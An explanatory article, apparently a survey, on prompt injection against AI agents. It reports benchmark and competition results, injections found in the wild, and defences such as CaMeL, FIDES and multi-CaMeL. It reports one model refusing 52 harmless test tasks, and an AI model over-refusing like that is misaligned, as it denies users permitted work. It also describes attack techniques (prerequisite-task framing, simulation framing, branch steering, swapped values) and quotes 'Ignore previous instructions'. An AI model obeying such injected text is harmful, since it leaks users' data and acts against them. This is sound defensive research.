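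Such a filter scores each text, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks the text. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also more legitimate messages. A filter that looks only at the text can't avoid some of these errors because, as Siu and colleagues point out, an instruction to delete a file may be an attack or part of a clean-up the user asked for.

### How AgentDojo measures resistance

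Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with 97 user tasks. An agent handles email and calendars, posts in Slack, books travel or manages a bank account. A test pairs a user's task, such as listing who is coming to a meeting, with an attacker's task, such as emailing an outsider. The attacker's instructions appear in material the agent has to read for the user's task. Software then checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

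A low attack success rate means little without a usefulness score, because an agent that refuses to read any email is perfectly secure but useless.

AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attack texts that anyone designing a defence can read in advance. Newer models may also resist these texts simply because they are familiar. AgentDojo's standard attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but an adaptive attack on the model succeeded 75% of the time.

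### Why repeated attempts matter

Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who emails 100 employees needs only one of their AI assistants to follow the injected instructions.

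Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a text that fails once will probably fail again on the same model, and some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the success rate would reach 79% after eight of them, but it took 200 to reach 78.6%. The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger. Even so, the success rate more than quadrupled with repeated attempts, so the one-attempt figure is not a reliable measure of the risk.

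### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, chose 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Ten target prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks.

The researchers attacked each defence with a program that wrote attack texts, ran them against the defended system, scored the results and used the most promising texts to write the next batch. One version trained this program with reinforcement learning. Another used a language model to repeatedly rewrite the best texts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers also used a method that needs access to a model's internals, but they consider it unreliable for language models.

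The table gives their results on AgentDojo for the rewriting attack. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, and all the other rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the attack never worked.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
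| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Prompting defenses did almost nothing to stop the attacks. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate the user's instructions from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Many successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do the user's. Reminding the model of the user's task doesn't stop these attacks, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of it.

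**Training** failed in a similar way. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case the researchers tried, often by imitating higher-ranked system text. They compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks didn't protect against new ones. Those classifiers gained real resistance only when training kept generating new attacks against the current model, and they resisted only the kinds of attack it generated.

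**Filters** did somewhat better but made the agent much less useful. With PIGuard, the most resistant filter, Gemini completed 39% of user tasks instead of 74%. A less strict setting would recover some of those tasks but might also let more attacks through. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter that blocked them would also block many real ones.

The remaining two injection defences rely on a test the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. The attack evaded this test by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON treats the call as caused by the tools' text. On Llama 3.3 70B,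 the attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the method and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge.

#### People against the same defences

The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants attacked defended and undefended agents without knowing which were defended. Participants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the rewriting program attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%.

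However, the program had only one run at each scenario, while up to several hundred people worked on each. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the program did better than the other two.

### Whether a costlier attack is worth having

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with ample resources could break each defence, not how much it would cost. They therefore gave their attack program the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider usually can't see, and let it make hundreds of attempts without being noticed. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if someone can break it with a day's use of rented computers.

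Someone running a mail system may still reasonably care how much work an attack takes. A real attacker may get only one chance with a particular employee, and each failed email is evidence that an attack is under way. The table shows that some defences made the attacker work harder. The attacker needed 37 queries against MetaSecAlign, compared with 14 against the ordinary Llama model, and MetaSecAlign also completed more user tasks. In the contest, MELON lowered the share of successful submissions on five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful in practice against unsophisticated attacks.

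But 37 or even 46 queries are a small obstacle for an attacker who can practise in private. Khan tried his attack on a copy of Cline's project, and Radware kept revising its email to ChatGPT until one version worked. The victim would not have noticed the failed attempts in either case. Adapting an attack is also getting easier. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes AI coding assistants that read a defence's code, work out its hidden assumptions and write attacks tailored to them. They raised attack success rates against Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence, DRIFT, by up to 50–60%.

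A filter that rarely interferes with legitimate work is worth running because it stops crude attacks with little effort. But having a filter doesn't make it safe for a company to give an agent access to its payroll.

### What two public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their deployers' policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. When the researchers reused a selection of the attacks, models committed between 20% and 60% of the targeted violations after one query, and most models approached 100% after ten. Indirect injection worked better than direct attacks.

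Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later contest limited to indirect injection. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its answer to the user. For example, an agent might mark an urgent contract email as read and then omit it from its inbox summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

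Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, participants made about 12,000 attempts on it and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). They beat Gemini in all 37. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

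Skill at other tasks did not predict resistance well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more, which is encouraging for efforts to train models to resist attacks. Claude and GPT models resisted attacks clearly better than most others.

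Researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44–81% of the time, while only 2.5% of all the attacks worked on Opus 4.5. One kind of text, which told the model it was inside a simulation with special controls, needed only minor changes to work in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop a text against the most resistant model and expect it to work on many others.

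These percentages are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Participants could read the conversation before the injection point and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a stranger sending an email would have to guess. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them easier to attack. In the reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

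### Figures for newer commercial models

The companies publish their own results, but they use different attacks and count success differently. The VentureBeat figures for Opus 4.6 are the easiest to interpret because they come with the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. Digital Applied (2026) reports coding results for two later Claude models. OpenAI's figures, in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, come from an August 2026 update and show the share of attack attempts that succeeded. The Gemini figure is from the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues.

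| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 200 adaptive attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
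| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 adaptive attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks, share of attempts | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks, share of attempts | 3.77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Attacks that had already beaten another model | 16% |

Comparisons within one company's test are safer than comparisons across companies, so this table does not establish that Fable 5 is nine times as resistant as GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.6 was far more resistant when writing code than when controlling a screen, and its safeguards reduced successful attacks on screen control by about a quarter. Fable 5 was more resistant than Opus 4.8 when coding. Gemini 3 Pro's 16% was a large improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45% in the same reruns.

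GPT-5.6 Sol resisted direct attacks much better than indirect ones. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained through self-play. Self-play is closer to the training that worked for image classifiers than a fixed list of attacks would be. But a low score against GPT-Red mainly measures resistance to GPT-Red's attacks, and people or another program might find different ones.

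Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, broadly comparable to its predecessors and reported that it had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark by Gray Swan. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both assessments could be right, because Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and screen control, which means it improved on one predecessor and fell behind the other.

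All three companies have since released newer models. The gap between coding and screen control will probably last longer than any single percentage, because a screen can show an agent advertisements, comments and pop-ups from many strangers at once.

### Injection outside the laboratory

Attackers have begun to plant instructions for agents on public websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises separate studies that Google and the security company Forcepoint published in April 2026. Google searched an archive that collects 2–3 billion web pages a month and found that malicious injections had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Many of the injections it found were pranks or harmless requests, such as telling an agent to write like a bird. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint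 found the same templates on several sites.

Forcepoint described ten prompt injections, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One was an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to delete files, and another to hand over a secret key. Common openings included "Ignore previous instructions", which is about the easiest phrase for a filter to catch. Forcepoint had searched for such phrases, so subtler injections would not have appeared in its sample.

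The security company Zscaler found two websites that targeted AI agents. One posed as documentation for a software package and asked agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Zscaler tested this attack on 26 models in a sandbox and that four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. Trained resistance seems to protect most models against an attack of this quality.

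*Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint saw people on closed forums developing and selling tools for indirect injection by late July. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that another company, Bitsight, followed 16 forums from February to August and found that mentions of agents, indirect injection and MCP rose by 67%. Jailbreaking was still the most popular AI topic there. These posts and advertisements are evidence that criminals are interested in such attacks, but they do not establish that the attacks succeed.

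In the most unusual case, a large, legitimate company, Alibaba Cloud, admitted on 2 December 2026 that its service had sent instructions to customers' AI agents inside error messages (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). A developer had noticed that ordinary requests through the company's command-line tool returned a long block of English with instructions for his agent to provide his login name, his public internet address, the location of his project's code, and the agent's own instructions and list of tools.

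Alibaba Cloud called this a measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop delivering such measures as prompts. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The reply came from Alibaba Cloud's genuine address with a valid certificate, so an agent that trusted established suppliers would have had no reason to be suspicious.

### Two readings of a short record

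OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for language models, but notes that few incidents are public. Most of the serious cases, such as EchoLeak and Meged's attacks on coding agents, were demonstrations by researchers. The attack on Cline is probably the best-documented exception, though nobody has found the issue that started it.

The reassuring explanation is that attackers don't find injection very useful. The forums Bitsight examined were full of stolen keys and jailbreaks, which work more predictably than hidden instructions that an agent may not follow. Many assistants still can't spend money or change anything important, and the injections found on public websites are crude enough for most models to ignore. On this view, the laboratory results show what a determined expert could do, but few such experts have a reason to try.

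Others think the record is short because people don't notice the attacks. A successful injection can leave the user with a normal answer, as EchoLeak did, and the thousands of concealed successes in Dziemian and colleagues' contest suggest that this isn't hard to do. Google's survey covered only public web pages, so it could not have found injections in private email or company files. Agents with access to money and code are also fairly new. David C's history of SQL injection fits this view, because researchers described that flaw years before attacks peaked.

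Some accounts make the record of prompt injection incidents look longer than it is. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, based on a separate OWASP report about agents, relies partly on OWASP linking injection to six of its ten risk categories, which doesn't show how many incidents injection caused. Three of the article's main examples, the March attack on LiteLLM, the postmark-mcp package and the Replit deletion, didn't need an injected instruction.

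The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially for an agent that reads private mail, because nobody outside the company could count the attacks. The small number is better evidence that mass attacks through ordinary web pages haven't yet been worthwhile for attackers.

### Whether anyone expects a complete solution

In a December 2025 discussion of its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. David C makes a similar prediction for current models in a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI keeps looking for new attacks, trains against them and adds further layers of protection, while David C would keep language models out of some systems altogether.

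The comparison with fraud is imperfect because a bank can often reverse a payment, but a company can't make a secret confidential again once a stranger has read it.

Both predictions are about making models and filters resist every malicious text. Nasr and colleagues left defences such as CaMeL out of their AgentDojo tests because these fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. In most of the chosen scenarios, this guarantees that the attack fails, however persuasive the text. They add that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful.

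## CaMeL: limiting what injected text can do by design

CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses software around the model to limit the harm the model can do if it follows an attacker's instructions. The design assumes that filters and training the model to resist such instructions will sometimes fail. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives the reasoning as a rule of thumb: whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do by mistake or because of a prompt injection.

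### Willison's two models

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and an ordinary software controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other outside text, and has no tools.

The privileged model must never read what the quarantined model writes, because an injected instruction could survive in a summary. The controller therefore stores each piece of outside text under a name, and the privileged model handles only the names. When a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email as `VAR1`, have the quarantined model summarise `VAR1`, and show the user the result, `VAR2`. Willison allowed one exception, which lets the privileged model read an answer from a fixed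 list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list and a category name can't carry an instruction.

He called his solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build than an ordinary assistant and less pleasant to use, and a programming mistake that passes outside text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace the underlying ideas to the 1970s. In 1976 Denning described information-flow control, in which labels stay with data as a program copies and combines it. Biba's integrity model of 1977 barred a program that had read unreliable data from changing more trusted data. Narisetty and colleagues also point to the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection. A privileged model that plans before reading any outside text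 protects an agent in a similar way.

### How CaMeL handles a request

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues kept Willison's two models and turned the controller into an interpreter, a program that runs other programs:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
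2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model with a question and a required form for the answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as Python functions that look at the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allow or deny the call.

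A value made from other values inherits their labels. If a program combines *x* and *y* into *z*, the usual rule is

$$\text{sources}(z)=\text{sources}(x)\cup\text{sources}(y),\qquad \text{readers}(z)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)$$

Suppose a summary draws on one file that Ann and Bob may read and another that Bob and Carol may read. The summary has both files as sources, and only Bob may read it.

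The split also helps privacy. The company that provides the privileged model receives the request but not the emails and files. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a smaller model on the user's own computer can do it.

### Sending Bob a document

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces the example that Debenedetti and colleagues used. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain his address and the document's name. In simplified form, the privileged model might write:

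```
notes    = find_file("notes of last meeting")
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker can edit the notes and adds a command to forward the payroll file to an outside address. An ordinary agent would read the command and might follow it. Willison's two-model design stops this attack because the privileged model plans the task without reading the notes, so its plan has no step that forwards the payroll file, and the quarantined model has no tool for sending anything.

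The attacker then tries something simpler and replaces Bob's address with their own. Every step runs as planned, and the document goes to the attacker. The two-model design doesn't prevent this because the attacker changed only a value, not the steps. The notes don't need to contain an instruction, since a false address is enough.

CaMeL's labels catch it. In this example they might be:

| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
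|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Notes file, which outsiders can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| `title` | Notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | Notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | Company drive, under a name taken from the notes | The user, Bob and the sales team |

Suppose the policy for `send_email` allows an attachment only if the recipient already has permission to read it. The attacker's address doesn't belong to any of the document's readers, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

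Willison describes a different policy, under which the system asks the user before sending the email unless the address is known and trusted. That would also stop the attacker, but it would interrupt the user if Bob's real address was new to the system.

The attacker could also keep Bob's address but replace the document's name with that of a salary file. The policy on readers blocks this if Bob isn't allowed to open the salary file. If he is allowed, he receives the wrong document, but no data leaks.

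### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, separate CaMeL's protection into two parts. One is control-flow integrity, under which the agent follows only paths in a program written from the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which of the program's branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new branch, however persuasive it is. The other is the policy check before each tool call, which protects the user only as well as the policies are written.

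On AgentDojo, OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it. Narisetty and colleagues report that no injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended model, so a task that normally costs 10 cents would cost about 28 cents.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL and similar systems treat the user, the planning model and the tools' code as trusted, and the guarantee depends on these assumptions. CaMeL would therefore not have stopped the postmark-mcp package, which copied each email to its developer after the harness had approved the call. Poisoned tool descriptions are also a danger, because the privileged model reads them before it writes the program. A user who pastes a stranger's text into a request passes it directly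 to the privileged model.

The interpreter's tracking can also miss information revealed by a branch the program did not take, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus*. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private file mentions a merger. If the file doesn't mention one, the interpreter never runs the line that would have marked the value as private. The program can then send "no" to an outsider, who learns that the file doesn't mention a merger. Many such answers could together reveal a lot, even though each reveals very little. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two leaks of this general kind themselves.

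Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested CaMeL and similar defences on fixed lists of attacks, as they once did with filters. Narisetty's team tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a related defence that checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence, 4.2% with Progent, and 2.6% when the attack targeted Progent's weakest component. These results are encouraging but weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks, because the team used one handwritten attack and a small, 7-billion-parameter model. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

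### False answers, policies and unpredictable tasks

CaMeL controls actions and does not check whether an answer is true. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes the summary, and an instruction injected into the email can make it false. Showing the false summary to the user breaks no policy. Debenedetti and colleagues say they did not aim to prevent this. A shop's assistant that reads a planted seven-day returns limit would still repeat it to customers.

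Someone also has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence against prompt injection that doesn't just add more AI, but he is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires users to think about security policies. After two decades in application security, he still doesn't fully understand Amazon's system for managing access. A company can have one specialist write policies for all its staff, but a home user would probably depend on the vendor's defaults. Strict policies also produce more approval requests, which people stop reading.

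Some tasks can't be planned in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. These might include booking a room, paying a bill or writing to a client, and the privileged model has to write its program without seeing the list. It can include branches for expected tasks, but not for every possible one. If the model could read the list, it could plan for the actual tasks, but an attacker's entry on the list could also change the plan.

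Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on harmless tasks came from setting the plan too early. Sometimes the agent needed an extra step that became clear only after a tool replied. In other cases, the program requested data from one period, received data from a nearby one, and continued without detecting the mismatch. The researchers also had to add the exact reply format to each tool's description, because the program has to process replies that the privileged model never sees.

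### Agents that work by looking at a screen

An agent that controls a computer through its screen normally looks at a new screenshot before each click, but any screenshot may contain untrusted text. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write the whole plan without seeing the screen. A quarantined model looks at the screen during the task and answers questions such as whether a login page is open or where a button is.

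Plans for screen tasks have to cover far more possibilities. They averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that the agent didn't use on a given run.

Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, the protected agent completed 28% on its first attempt. It completed 57% when success on any of five attempts counted. The 57% figure is optimistic because a real user would need some way to tell which attempt had succeeded.

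Attackers can still exploit branches that are already in the plan, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most web plans include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. When the researchers made an advertisement look like a cookie notice, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught only some versions of this attack. Asking a second model to confirm what was on the screen didn't stop an attack that made tiny changes to an advertisement's pixels.

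Policies are also hard to apply here. A policy for `send_email` can check the recipient, but a click at a given point on the screen could delete a file or open a menu, depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues used no policies, so a system that could work out what each click would do might be safer than theirs.

### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL is one of several ways to restrict an agent without relying on the model's judgement. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a June 2025 paper by eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft, describes a set of design patterns for agents, which Willison (2025) summarises in a post of the same name. Each pattern makes an agent more resistant to injection by preventing it from doing arbitrary tasks.

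The most restrictive pattern lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A customer service agent built this way could open the page for changing a password, but couldn't answer a question about an email. In another pattern, a separate model processes each document and returns a limited answer, so a malicious CV can't affect the assessment of the other candidates. The patterns also include Willison's two models and CaMeL's written program. A developer with a narrow task can often use a simpler pattern instead of building an interpreter.

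Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, is simpler still. It extends Willison's lethal trifecta and names three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have any two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person must supervise it or another reliable check must approve its actions.

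A developer can apply this rule in an afternoon, without writing policies or labelling data. But the rule treats the whole agent as one unit. An assistant that reads outside mail, opens company files and sends replies has all three properties, so the rule requires supervision even when the assistant is answering a harmless question about opening hours. CaMeL can allow that reply and block only replies that contain confidential files.

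Two properties can also be enough for serious harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files can do damage without access to private data.

### FIDES, and its use in a product

Costa and colleagues developed FIDES at Microsoft. Like CaMeL, it labels data and checks policies before tool calls. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it.

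FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly by planning one step at a time. It hides untrusted results from the planning model in named variables, as Willison proposed. If the planning model needs a fact from one of them, a quarantined model can supply it in a narrow form, such as yes or no. The planning model can then use that answer to choose its next step, so it doesn't have to foresee everything at the start. In the screen tests by Foerster and colleagues, a FIDES version used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, because it sent the planning model the full history at every step. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many.

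FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it used suitable policies, but practical attacks worked against it and every other planner Costa and colleagues tested when the policies were turned off. When the policies applied to every planner, FIDES completed more tasks than a basic planner, by 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with OpenAI's o1. The policies blocked the basic planner more often because it put untrusted text straight into its context window.

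In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that triages GitHub issues, as Cline's did. A malicious issue from a stranger contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. If the model is fooled and reads the file, the contents have a private label. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. The framework also blocks all file writes while the stranger's issue is in the context window.

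Microsoft lists several weaknesses in FIDES. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES unsafely defaults to treating its output as trusted and public. Once the agent has read an untrusted issue, FIDES treats everything it does afterwards as untrusted unless the developer removes the text, so it may block legitimate work. Microsoft recommends ordinary tool calling for agents that have no sensitive tools, since the worst they can do is give a wrong answer.

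### Successors for teams of agents and for long plans

Companies increasingly use several agents that pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even when every agent uses CaMeL. In their test, a coordinating agent had to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. It got the data from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send the message.

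The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The instruction didn't affect the plans of the database agent or the coordinator, because their privileged models never read the data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the outsider.

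Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the message, and the interpreter rejects any message that contains data from a tool. The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. However, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so these familiar attacks are no longer a hard test for the best models.

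CaMeLoT addresses a different problem, which is that CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. If the program leaves out the approval step, CaMeL may discover this only after a long and expensive analysis of the alert. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a map of its possible states, then use a model checker, a tool that examines every path through the map. They can write the team's rule as

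$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{isolate}\Rightarrow\text{approved})$$

where **AG** means "at every point on every path". If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends it back to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program before any tool runs. It can also check that something eventually happens, for example that the agent closes every ticket it opens. To keep the map finite, it assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

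### Whether stronger models lose less

A model that writes better programs should lose less when it has to plan in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on office tasks and on industrial maintenance tasks, with no attacks. The table compares ordinary agents with multi-CaMeL:

| Model | Office tasks, ordinary | Office tasks, multi-CaMeL | Maintenance tasks, ordinary | Maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL |
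|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 88.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 26.8% |

On office tasks, the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, lost much less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On maintenance tasks, only GPT-5.5 did, losing 8 percentage points. Fable 5 lost 20.5 points, not much less than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25. Fable 5's office figures exclude 52 of the 97 tasks, harmless ones that it refused, perhaps because it associated the test with prompt injection. With those tasks included, its score fell from 69.1% to 52.6%.

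None of these runs used policies, so the losses come from planning in advance and from the separation between agents. GPT-5.5 lost about a quarter of the office tasks it could otherwise do. Policies that block calls or require approval would probably add to these losses.
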